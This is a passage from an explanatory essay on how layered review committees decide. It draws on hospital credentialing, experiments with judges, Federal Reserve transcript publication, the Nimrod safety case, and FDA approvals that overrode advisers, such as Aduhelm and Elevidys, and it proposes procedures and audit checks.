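The ballot should also include a third option, "not enough information." A member who has to choose between approving and rejecting may approve an incomplete file, because rejecting a surgeon over someone else's unanswered questionnaire seems unfair. Kadlec's committee could have used this option when Lakeview sent only the anesthesiologist's dates of employment. A member who chooses it should have to name the missing fact and who could supply it.

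Voting cannot correct a bias that most members share. In an experiment by Acai, undergraduates judged 42 invented files on residents, first alone and then in groups of about five. Each file listed the resident's results on six tasks, and some included an anecdote, for example that the assessors were known to be strict or that the resident had behaved unprofessionally. Acai also compared the decisions of five real competence committees on the same files with those of experienced people working alone.

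Most anecdotes swayed groups less than they swayed individuals, which is reassuring if the anecdotes are unreliable. Stories about unprofessional behavior, however, swayed student groups more than students working alone, though they swayed experienced committees less than experienced individuals. Acai suggests that committee members may already be uncomfortable using evidence that seems subjective, and that working in a group may make them more so.

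The files had no right answers, so the experienced committees may have been correct to discount the stories. A real committee could also have investigated them. But a story may be the only early warning about a dangerous doctor. At Lakeview, for example, nurses raised concerns about the anesthesiologist before the hospital had documented anything. A committee that hears such a story should try to confirm it before deciding how much weight to give it.

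### When everyone relies on everyone else

Committee members may also read a file less carefully because they expect the others to read it. Hemmer and Kelly list this diffusion of responsibility among the pitfalls of group decisions, but they don't measure it. The nurses in Westbrook and colleagues' simulation seemed to rely on each other in this way when they checked drugs in pairs. The effect could be larger in a committee of six, where each member has more people to rely on, but this is a guess.

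Suppose a surgeon's file is 200 pages long and page 140 contains a letter that contradicts her account of why she left a previous job. If each of six committee members has a 20 percent chance of reading that page closely, there is a 26 percent chance that nobody will (0.8⁶). A member solely responsible for checking her employment history might have only a 5 percent chance of missing it. The committee can therefore read the file more thoroughly with less total effort by dividing it up and recording who is responsible for each part.

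Dividing up the file leaves each part with only one careful reader. Two members could separately check the parts where an error would be most dangerous, such as surgical outcomes and past restrictions, and then compare notes.

Hurried meetings make all these problems worse. The Dutch pediatric committee that Duitsman and colleagues observed discussed 24 residents in 150 minutes at its first meeting, and members felt rushed toward the end. At the next meeting it discussed 12 residents in 120 minutes, which raised the average time per resident from about 6 minutes to 10. Members then had time to discuss each resident properly, but the committee did not check whether residents had dealt with the problems identified at the first meeting. A credentials committee that approves a surgeon with conditions could make the same mistake if nobody is responsible for checking that the surgeon meets them.

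### A workable procedure

For a credentials committee of six, these pieces could fit together as follows:

1. A week before the meeting, the administrator sends out the findings without the recommendation. Each member takes responsibility for part of the file and makes one outside inquiry.
2. Two days before, each member privately submits a provisional vote, the main reason for it, what would change it, and any relevant fact that is not in the file.
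3. The administrator schedules a full discussion of every case with a split vote or missing information, along with about one in ten of the unanimous cases.
4. At the meeting, members first go through the facts, including the new ones. The department chair then presents the recommendation, answers questions and leaves.
5. The assigned opponent makes the case against the recommendation. The other members then give their views, from the most junior to the chair.
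6. Members vote privately, using a threshold set in advance.

This would be excessive for a routine reappointment. For a surgeon who wants to perform high-risk operations, each member might spend two or three extra hours, mostly on the inquiries.

A hospital can find out whether the procedure is working by comparing the private judgments with what happened later:

| What may be going wrong | Sign to look for |
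|---|---|
| Members defer to the chair | Votes that change after discussion nearly always move toward the chair's provisional vote |
| The meeting has no effect | Almost no votes change over dozens of disputed cases (about a quarter of decisions changed in the study by Gaglione and colleagues) |
| Members discuss only what they all know | Facts that members submitted privately never come up, or nobody submits any |
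| Members leave the checking to others | Nobody notices a contradiction that the administrator has planted in a practice file |
| The opposition is only for show | The opponent's objections never lead to another inquiry, a condition or a changed vote |
| Members keep quiet to preserve harmony | The private vote is split after a discussion in which everyone seemed to agree |
| The committee has too many cases | Cases late in the agenda get less time and fewer questions than similar ones at the start |

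None of these signs would show whether the outcome depends on which committee gets the case. A hospital group could test for that by sending the same 20 old files, with the names removed, to two of its committees. Borderline files are the most useful, because committees probably agree on the easy ones. In Acai's experiment, the decisions of the five experienced committees often did not vary except on files where the resident had succeeded at exactly half the tasks.

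If two committees each approved half of the 20 files at random, they would agree on about 10. Agreement on 11 or 12 would therefore suggest that a borderline surgeon's chances depend largely on which committee she gets, even if the members of each committee agree with one another. Agreement on 18 would show that the committees apply similar standards, though both could be making the same mistakes.

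## Writing down the reasons

After a careful discussion and a private vote, a committee still has to decide what to write down. Its rules may require written reasons only for a disagreement, as they do for PeaceHealth Southwest Medical Center's executive committee.

Three separate arguments support requiring written reasons every time. Writing might improve the reviewer's own judgment, expecting a reader might make her more careful, and a record of the decision might let other people find her mistakes later. Any one of these can hold without the others. For example, a reviewer who writes her reasons and then shreds them may judge better, but an auditor would have nothing to check. A full transcript of a meeting would help the auditor but might make the meeting worse.

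### Writing before deciding

The most direct test of the first argument used serving judges in China. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, found that writing down reasons before deciding made judges less influenced by an irrelevant fact about the defendant. An earlier version in Liu's (2016) dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, gives detailed results for 145 judges.

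The judges read about a woman who chased three robbers in her car, hit their motorcycle and fatally injured one of them. They had to decide whether this was lawful self-defense or manslaughter, and choose a sentence. Some of them also read that the woman was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, so it should not have affected this one.

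| What the judges did first | Average sentence, no mention of a bribe | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (decided directly) | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
| Wrote down their reasons | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| Waited at least one minute | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

Writing down reasons shrank the gap by about three-quarters. However, each group had fewer than 30 judges and the reduction was marginally significant, so the true effect could be much smaller.

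The one-minute wait reduced the gap in sentences as much as writing did, which suggests that the benefit comes mostly from thinking for longer. (Writing also reduced the gap in conviction rates and the wait did not, but those differences could easily be due to chance.) A committee could therefore get some of the benefit with almost no extra work by making members pause before they vote, though it would have no record of their reasons afterward.

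In a second case, about a theft, the extra fact was a recent conviction, which Chinese law requires judges to consider. It added about a year to the sentence whichever procedure the judges followed, so writing did not simply push everyone toward the same sentence.

It also matters when judges write their reasons. In another of Liu's experiments, all the judges wrote reasons, some before deciding and others afterward. In the case they judged, a poor man had injured someone with his motorcycle while rushing his pregnant wife to the hospital, and the law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. Judges who wrote first awarded an average of about 183,000 yuan, compared with 138,000 among those who decided first. Liu interprets the higher figure as closer to the law.

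This is a problem for ordinary minutes, because someone usually writes them after the vote, and often that person is not on the committee. In the 2018 article, Liu also tested what happens when judges delegate the writing, as many do to their law clerks, and found that delegating reinforced the judges' biases. A credentials committee that votes and then asks its coordinator to draft the reasons should not expect the drafting to improve its judgment.

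Reasons written after a decision can also mislead readers. Liu and Li (2019) found in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* that judges may use various legal techniques to justify a decision influenced by an improper factor. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments on judges, also distinguishes reasons that come before a decision, which reduce bias, from reasons that rationalize it later.

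These experiments all test for bias in invented legal cases, not whether writing helps a reviewer notice that a surgeon's file is missing a letter. Writing may also do harm, since some research that Liu reviews found that deliberation can worsen judgments of taste. A senior surgeon who watches an applicant operate and feels that something is wrong might drop the matter if she can't put it into words. The form could let her write "I am uneasy and cannot say why," which would be a good reason to watch a few more operations, though not to reject the applicant.

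### Writing for a reader

In psychology, accountability means expecting to have to justify yourself to somebody. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on it in 1999 and found that it improves thinking only under specific conditions. People are most self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain how they reached it to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know.

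People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to move toward it. When they have already committed themselves, they tend to put their effort into defending the decision. When the audience cares only about results, they have less reason to examine how they are deciding. Hall (2015) cites the same review as evidence that accountability can either weaken or amplify biases. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) uses it to warn that simply demanding more accountability will not fix intelligence agencies. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability nearly always affects how people decide, but not always for the better.

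Most of these experiments took place in laboratories. *Do the Right Thing* tested staff at several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasize whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Hospitals often get these conditions wrong. Suppose a credentials committee addresses its written reasons to a chief executive who has spent a year looking for a spine surgeon. The members know the chief executive wants an approval, so having to write reasons could make them more likely to approve. They would do better to write for a reviewer from another hospital, chosen after the decision, who assesses how they handled the evidence. If they expect blame only when an approved surgeon harms someone, they also have a reason to reject every doubtful applicant, because nobody will trace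 a mistaken rejection back to them.

Some readers may be too remote to affect a decision. Liu told one group of judges that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously. In that group, 16 of 25 ordered full compensation, compared with 18 of 29 judges who were told nothing, so the warning had no detectable effect. But Engel describes an experiment in which the possibility of an appeal made decisions more accurate. People probably think more carefully when a reader can overturn their decision than when students will discuss it.

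### How publication changed the Federal Reserve

The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee shows what happens when a committee learns that its discussions will be published. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and most members believed that only the minutes were kept. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, they learned that staff had also kept nearly verbatim transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts after a five-year delay, and later applied the same policy to new meetings. Its chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would stop members from airing "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions."

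Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared what 19 members said in the four years before and after the discovery. At each meeting, members discussed the economy, for which they had prepared, and policy, where Greenspan opened the discussion by proposing a decision.

| Average change per member | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
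| Words spoken | +10% | +30% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +45% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −16% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −29% |

Members brought more data and made longer speeches, but they talked to each other less in the policy discussion. Publication may not explain all of this. The Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed some short interruptions, and the economy also changed.

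Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings, on the theory that newcomers have more of a reputation to build. Compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed, a newcomer's use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by about half. In the policy discussion, the newcomer's questions fell by about half and statements by a third. Newcomers also became more likely to go along with Greenspan's proposal, but this effect was only 3.5 percent and lost statistical significance in one alternative version of the analysis.

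So publication seems to have produced both better preparation and more conformity. To find out which mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how well each member's topics predicted what the others discussed later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan, so they conclude that better preparation outweighed conformity. This is reasonable evidence that newcomers had more to contribute, but influential members can still be wrong, and Hansen and colleagues do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

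In another encouraging sign, LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) reports that the share of sentences containing words associated with reasoning rose from 14.3 percent before the change to 18.6 percent afterward. Prepared speeches probably contain more of these words whether or not anyone is listening.

Sweden's central bank made a stronger change in 2007, when it began naming members in minutes published about ten days after each meeting. *The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee* (Apel, Blix Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) found that members then explained their views more fully, interacted less and referred more often to their own earlier positions. Referring to earlier positions could make it harder for members to change their minds. Newstalk ZB's *Reserve Bank to start disclosing individual Monetary Policy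 Committee members' views* reports that a former governor of New Zealand's central bank had a similar worry about publishing members' views there. The Swedish members had usually made up their minds before the meeting, so they had less open discussion to lose than a committee that forms its views in the meeting.

### What an auditor needs

The third argument for written reasons is in some ways the easiest to accept, since nobody can check reasoning that was never recorded. Ordinary minutes are not much use for this, because an entry such as "The committee discussed the application and recommended approval" could describe either a good decision or a terrible one.

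An auditor needs to know what the committee believed when it made the decision, and people remember this badly once they know what happened. Engel notes that judges show hindsight bias, raising their estimate of how likely an event was after learning that it occurred. A reviewer who approved a surgeon may sincerely remember having had doubts if the surgeon later harmed a patient. The auditor may be just as biased, and see an obvious warning in a file that looked ordinary at the time. One solution is to give the auditor a mix of files from decisions that turned out well and badly, with the outcomes removed, and ask which decisions the evidence supported.

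The record also has to link each reason to a piece of evidence. Suppose the committee writes that it rejected a surgeon because she had done only 30 operations of the kind she wanted to perform. The auditor can check whether the committee approved other surgeons who had done fewer. If it approved several, the low number was probably not the real reason, or at least not the only one. This works only if the committee records its reasons for approvals as carefully as those for rejections, and keeps earlier drafts, since the final version may not show earlier changes. At the European bank where loan officers altered customers' debts, the final applications looked fine.

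Forecasts make a record much easier to check. Before voting, each member could write down the probability that the hospital will have to restrict the surgeon's privileges for safety reasons within two years. If a member writes 5 percent for each of 100 surgeons and the hospital restricts 12 of them, the member is almost certainly too optimistic, because a true rate of 5 percent would produce 12 or more restrictions less than 1 percent of the time. But with only 20 surgeons, three or more restrictions would happen by chance about 8 percent of the time, so a small hospital would need many years of records or would have to pool its records with other hospitals.

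### Safety cases

Engineers use a more demanding form of written reasons called a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. AI developers now make comparable arguments about models in their risk reports.

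A safety case starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence a reader can check. For a surgeon, the main claim might be that she can safely perform robotic bowel operations at this hospital. That depends on her skill, whether the nurses know the equipment, and whether someone can treat a complication overnight. A credentials file normally covers only her skill. Setting out the whole argument makes it easier to notice that evidence for the other two is missing.

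But a safety case can also become paperwork that people write to confirm what they already believe. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, was supposed to identify this kind of danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official *Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems, the contractor that did most of the analysis, left 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, including the fire hazard from the duct, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported signing off the work without having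 read BAE's reports. The Ministry of Defence's project team then classed the fire hazard as tolerable. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

On paper this was layered review, with an analyst, an independent check and a final approval. Each organization could point to the others' involvement, and the thick file gave the impression that someone had thought the risks through. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them short and easy to understand. The new name is useful because someone trying to show that an aircraft is safe will look for different evidence than someone trying to find what could bring it down.

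An assessor can test for the same problem by asking what changed because somebody wrote the document. If 30 safety cases in a row have led to no repair, restriction or further test, the writers had probably reached their conclusions beforehand. The assessor should also count the items still open at approval and check whether the approver knew the number.

### Who gets to see the record

A candid record can hurt the people who write it. A doctor who writes that a colleague is dangerous may have to keep working with that colleague, and may worry that the colleague or an injured patient will sue. Nearly every US state therefore has a peer-review privilege, which generally stops people from obtaining a hospital review committee's records for a malpractice case. Patients can still get their own medical records. The details vary by state. In Florida, for example, voters gave patients access to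 records of adverse medical incidents in 2004.

The privilege should make reviewers more willing to criticize each other in writing, which teachers in the medical training studies found so difficult. But it also hides mistakes from patients and researchers. If a committee ignored a clear warning and approved an unsafe surgeon, the people she injured may never find out. Secrecy is probably also one reason there is so little direct evidence on credentialing.

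In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to create a similar privilege for universities' tenure reviews. The university argued that disclosure would make reviewers less candid. The court accepted that some might be, but thought that others might support their opinions with specific examples to avoid accusations of bias. Something like both later happened at the Federal Reserve, where members cited more numbers and asked fewer questions.

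The Bank of England tries to make members prepare for its interest-rate meetings without making them conform. Members debate freely on the first day and explain their positions on the second, and the bank publishes a transcript of only the second day, after eight years. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, recommended this arrangement in 2014. In Hays's *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, the economist Ellen Meade, a former Fed adviser, explains that it lets people voice a half-formed judgment without fear of looking stupid. Meade is not sure that the Fed needs this approach, because its meetings were already fairly wide-ranging when she left in 2021.

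A credentials committee could copy this by recording the facts, votes and final reasons but not the exploratory discussion. Facts first raised in that discussion still have to go in the record. Otherwise warnings can be lost, as the Thiokol engineers' objections were after their managers left the call to confer. Outside auditors could read the full records under a duty of confidentiality and publish only totals, such as how often committees approved a surgeon with an unanswered question in her file. A 2005 federal law already allows something similar by protecting safety information that hospitals send to organizations that pool and analyze it.

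### A decision record on one page

The record does not have to be long. Here is one for an invented surgeon, Dr. Ames, from a committee of six:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should Dr. Ames receive privileges to perform robotic bowel operations here? |
| Evidence for | She has done 64 in three years, according to her last hospital's operating-room log. Three patients needed an unplanned second operation (our department: 9 of 210). Her last hospital answered every question and reported no restrictions. |
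| Evidence against | A senior colleague was in the room for 41 of the 64. She has not operated for seven months. |
| Unknown | How she performs over a longer period without a senior colleague. Whether 11 patients who moved away had later complications; Dr. Shah will ask their doctors by April 1. |
| Forecasts | Chance that we restrict her privileges for safety reasons within two years: 3, 5, 5, 8, 10 and 25 percent. |
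| Votes | Needed for approval: 4 of 6. Before the meeting: 3 approve, 1 reject, 2 not enough information. Final: 5 approve with conditions, 1 reject. Two members changed their votes after seeing the full log. |
| Dissent | Dr. Lee: "She has done only 23 alone, with one second operation. A surgeon with twice our rate would have one or none in 23 about 40 percent of the time." |
| Conditions | Dr. Ortiz observes her first 10 operations and reports after each one. |
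| What would reverse this | We suspend the privilege and meet again if two of her first 15 patients need an unplanned second operation, or if Dr. Ortiz has to take over. |
| Review date | September 3, or after 15 operations if that is sooner. Dr. Shah is responsible. |

Members should write their forecasts and main reasons before the meeting, and the chair should fill in the evidence and the unknowns before the final vote. That leaves only the votes, the dissent and any late changes to record afterward. Dr. Lee writes the dissent herself, since a colleague who disagrees with her might tone it down.

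A numerical threshold for reversing the decision also lets someone check how well the rule detects unsafe surgeons. If Dr. Ames is as safe as the department's average surgeon, there is about a 13 percent chance that at least two of her first 15 patients will need a second operation. If her complication rate is twice the average, the chance is about 37 percent. The rule would therefore miss most surgeons with twice the average rate, so the committee has to rely more on Dr. Ortiz's reports from the operating room.

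## The third stage: the final decision and the power to override

The committee voted five to one to give Dr. Ames robotic surgery privileges, with conditions. In layered review, that vote is only a recommendation, and its value depends on what the final decision-maker is allowed to do with it.

### Four different powers

Institutions give their final decision-makers various combinations of four powers:

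- to approve only what the committee approved, so that the committee's rejections are final
- to reject a case the committee approved (a veto)
- to approve a case the committee rejected (a rescue)
- to hear about the committee's decision afterward, when it has already taken effect

Approval in series protects patients because a rejection at either stage stops the case. This requires that the committee's rejections be final and that the final decision-maker be able to veto its approvals. If she can rescue a case the committee rejected, the committee can no longer stop it. If she learns of an approval only afterward, her veto comes too late for any patient the surgeon has already operated on.

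In the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants, 50 were unsafe. Suppose the committee as a whole and the final decision-maker each approve 90 percent of the safe surgeons and 30 percent of the unsafe ones, and that their errors are independent.

| What the final decision-maker can do | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Sign whatever the committee approved, and nothing else | 15 | 95 |
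| Veto but not rescue | 4.5 | 180.5 |
| Rescue but not veto | 25.5 | 9.5 |
| Both veto and rescue | 15 | 95 |
| Hear afterward | 15 | 95 |

A final reviewer who can reject cases the committee approved and approve cases it rejected is deciding every case alone. Unless she gives the committee's view some weight, the hospital has single-reviewer approval with the added expense of a committee. In Perri's model of tenure decisions, the same discretion lets a second committee admit more weak candidates.

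Rescues are not always a mistake, though. By the earlier break-even calculation, a hospital that considers a false approval less than about eight times as bad as a false rejection should want the power to make them. The Medicare rule allows this, since the board only has to consider the medical staff's recommendation.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug. For some drugs, it first convenes an advisory committee of mostly outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and usually vote. The vote does not bind the FDA, which can reject a drug the committee supported or approve one the committee opposed.

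Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency's action matched the vote in 88 percent of the cases they could compare. For new drugs, however, the kind of disagreement depends on how long one waits before counting:

| When they counted | Committee in favor, FDA had not approved | Committee against, FDA had approved |
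|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 22 of 149 (15%) | 8 of 66 (12%) |
| November 30, 2022 | 5 of 147 (3%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The second row leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.)

After one year the FDA looks stricter than its advisers, because in 22 of the 30 disagreements it had held back a drug they supported. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found a similar pattern in 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA went against the committee 22 percent of the time and was the stricter one in three-quarters of those cases. Disagreement was more likely when the committee was divided. Over a longer period the pattern reverses, because the FDA eventually approves nearly every drug its advisers supported and a third of those they opposed.

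Many of the late approvals probably aren't overrides in the ordinary sense, because the company had time to gather new evidence. Half of the 26 drugs approved after a negative vote took 700 days or more, compared with a median of 74 days after a positive vote. But the FDA seldom showed the new evidence to the committee. It brought only six of the 26 back for a second vote, and the committee changed its mind about all six. In two other cases, the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, the advisers had voted to wait for trial results and the FDA approved the drug without waiting.

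The high rate of agreement does not prove that the votes influence the FDA. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may just be good at predicting what the agency will do, or that the agency may organize the committee to get the answer it wants. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* allows a rough check on the second possibility, because half the voting members at the 88 meetings it covers were temporary. Temporary members' recommendations matched the FDA's action 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for permanent members, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

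The FDA can also avoid a disagreement by not consulting a committee. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. According to an earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite, the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021. Making a committee's rejections binding would offer little protection if the final decision-maker could still choose which cases the committee reviewed.

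### Aducanumab: a different question

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, although none of the 11 advisers had supported it.

Biogen had stopped its two final-stage trials in March 2019, after an independent committee judged them unlikely to succeed. When the company reanalyzed the data, one trial seemed to show that the drug slowed patients' decline and the other did not. FDA staff then worked on the data with Biogen. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year. The FDA's statisticians raised concerns, and from about October 2019 they were no longer invited to the working group.

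The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The statisticians saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due, and the agency's internal review later found that the document favored approval. Even so, ten advisers voted that the successful trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain.

In April 2021 an internal FDA council also responded unfavorably to ordinary approval. Within three weeks, the agency switched to accelerated approval, which lets companies sell a drug for a serious disease if it improves a surrogate endpoint, such as a scan result, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The surrogate for aducanumab was amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain that the drug reduces. The agency did not ask the advisory committee whether reducing plaque was reasonably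 likely to predict a benefit.

Dunn (2021) defended the decision in a letter to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*. Patients had not had a new treatment since 2003, the evidence that the drug reduced plaque was strong, and the law allows some remaining uncertainty if the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. The advisers had voted on a different question, the evidence of clinical benefit. Peter Stein, who directed the FDA's office of new drugs, agreed with this approach but accepted that the data were too weak for standard approval, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *Insights into FDA’s decision to approve Biogen’s Aduhelm* (2021).

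Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reports that Sylva Collins, who directed the FDA's biostatistics office, thought the evidence was insufficient for any kind of approval. The FDA had never indicated that it would accept amyloid as a surrogate. It approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease in general, although Biogen had tested it only in the early stages, and narrowed the approval a month later. It gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete the confirmatory trial.

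Three advisers resigned in protest. In 2022 Medicare restricted coverage to patients in approved studies, and in January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling the drug. Later trials gave mixed support to the idea behind the approval. Lecanemab, which also targets amyloid, slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people, but gantenerumab failed in two trials. Dunn may have been partly right about amyloid, though that would not show that aducanumab itself helped patients.

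The procedural fault is easier to judge. The FDA got an answer it could not use, changed the question and did not put the new question to the people who had answered the first. The two months between the council's meeting and the approval should have been enough for another one-day meeting.

### Elevidys: overruling the reviewers

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that mainly affects boys and gradually destroys their muscles. It is meant to make the body produce a shortened version of the muscle protein that patients lack. In May 2023 an FDA advisory committee voted 8 to 6 in favor of accelerated approval, but the agency's clinical and statistical reviewers recommended against it.

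Peter Marks, who directed the FDA center responsible for gene therapies, sided with the committee, but only for children aged 4 and 5 who could walk. In *Center Director Decisional Memo* (2023), he noted that treated children of that age had gained 4.3 points on a movement scale, compared with 1.9 on placebo. The trial's data on 6- and 7-year-olds were not convincing. He also warned that an ineffective gene therapy could harm older children by causing antibodies that might prevent them from receiving a better one later.

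The trial meant to confirm the benefit missed its main goal. Among 125 boys, those who received Elevidys gained only 0.65 points more than those on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.24). Sarepta, the manufacturer, nevertheless applied to widen the approval. Three review teams and two senior officials recommended rejecting the application, according to BioPharma Dive. In June 2024 Marks overruled them, granting full approval for patients aged 4 and over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not.

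In a second memo, Marks argued that the trial's other measures were compelling. Treated boys improved more than the placebo group, by 0.64 seconds in getting up from the floor and by 0.42 seconds in covering 10 meters. The FDA had already accepted the time to get up from the floor as the main measure for another Duchenne drug. The p-value for that measure was 0.0025, which stays below the usual limit of 0.05 even when multiplied by ten to allow for ten comparisons. While they wait for another trial, boys with Duchenne also lose abilities they cannot regain.

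However, researchers name a main measure in advance so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterward. Another measure, a 100-meter walk, showed no clear benefit. The evidence on patients who could not walk was much thinner, coming from eight people with no placebo group. Marks relied heavily on the drug working similarly in patients who could walk and those who could not, and acknowledged that the safety data were limited. Nobody in the main group of six had a serious adverse event, but a treatment that seriously harms one patient in five would cause no serious harm in a group of six about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶).

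Two patients who could not walk died in March and June 2025 after liver injury linked to Elevidys. A participant in a trial of another gene therapy that used the same virus also died, and in July the FDA asked Sarepta to halt all shipments. BioSpace's *Balancing Safety Access in Rare Disease*, an opinion article, argues that the halt was too broad because it cut off patients who could walk, even though Sarepta had reported no new safety problem among them. The halt was temporary for those patients. In November the FDA required its most prominent warning on the label and withdrew the approval for patients who cannot walk.

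If Marks had followed the reviewers' recommendation, the FDA would not have approved the drug for the group in which both patients died. But the deaths do not simply prove the reviewers right, because they and Marks had agreed about the drug's safety and disagreed about whether it worked.

The decision looks better for patients who can walk. BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment* reports results from January 2026 in which the disease progressed 70 to 73 percent more slowly on two timed tests in treated patients than in an external control group of similar patients from outside the trial. However, Marks wrote in 2023 that external controls were not helpful for judging Elevidys because the disease and its care vary so much.

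In September 2026 the approval still covered only patients who can walk, according to Sarepta Therapeutics (2026). The company is testing whether a drug that suppresses the immune system can protect the livers of patients who can't. The trial will include about 25 patients, and the company expects 12-week data in early 2027. This trial would have been more useful before the 2024 approval. Marks could have limited that approval to patients who could walk and waited for better data on the rest, much as the 2023 decision had separated children by age.

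### A committee of senior leaders

In June 2025 FDA leaders announced a plan to make committee review much faster. Companies whose drugs served national priorities could receive a voucher for a review lasting one to two months instead of 10 to 12. A team of physicians and scientists would study the data in advance and then meet for a day, much as hospital specialists meet in tumor boards to decide how to treat a cancer patient.

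Associated Press' *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program* reported in January 2026 that a committee of senior leaders voted on approvals, while the staff who reviewed the data had no vote. Normally, the director of a drug office approves a drug after consulting the review team. Two senior officials declined to sign approvals under the program because of legal doubts. Responsibility for signing then passed to a deputy of Vinay Prasad, the chief medical officer, who led the committee.

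The program's first four approvals all came within two months, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. One was for a combination of cancer drugs that had cut deaths by 54 percent in a trial. But another was for an antibiotic first approved in 2002, and a third was for a higher dose of an existing obesity drug. People familiar with the program told the Associated Press that staff had chosen some early candidates because they could review them quickly. The speed of these approvals is therefore weak evidence of how the method would handle a difficult drug. The FDA also rejected at least one drug and delayed two others, partly over safety.

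Nobody has published error rates for these reviews, and it is too early to know how the approved drugs will perform. There has been at least one dispute about interference by senior officials. In June 2026 an FDA memo confirmed that Tracy Beth Høeg, a former acting head of the drug center, had intervened in the review of the diabetes drug Tzield, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’*.

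By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers. BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* describes Reuters' findings that the leaders' council had become inactive and that the agency had awarded no new vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. An FDA spokesperson replied that the program was continuing and career staff were still evaluating applications. Five of the 12 approvals came after Makary left, and the council did not vet the latest two, so fast reviews apparently do not require a vote by senior leaders.

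### The board that approves everything

A final decision-maker can also fail by never saying no. In the example, the committee sends the board 870 surgeons, 15 of them unsafe. If the board approves them all, it prevents no errors, and the hospital still has to wait for it to meet.

A good committee leaves the board little to reject, so a long run of approvals does not prove that the board approves files without careful review. But if a careful board would reject one surgeon in 100, it would approve 300 in a row only about 5 percent of the time. An assessor could also check whether the board ever sends a file back with a question.

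American courts gave boards a reason to look more closely. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled for the football player who had lost part of his leg. The court held that the jury could consider the hospital's own bylaws, state licensing rules and accreditation standards as evidence of what it should have done, so a hospital that ignored its written rules risked having them used against it in court.

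In *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981), the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the appointment itself. A surgeon had permanently injured a patient during a hip operation. The hospital had appointed him without checking his application, although other hospitals had denied or restricted his privileges. The court held that a hospital must take reasonable care in choosing its doctors, and that it is responsible for what a proper check would have revealed, even if its board never asked for one.

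There is a good argument for placing this responsibility on the hospital, because it earns money from the surgeon's operations and can investigate her history, while a patient usually can't. The threat of a lawsuit also gives the board an incentive to find problems, similar to the incentive the European bank's risk managers had. But that threat can make a board too cautious, since patients sue only over false approvals.

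### Rules for overrides

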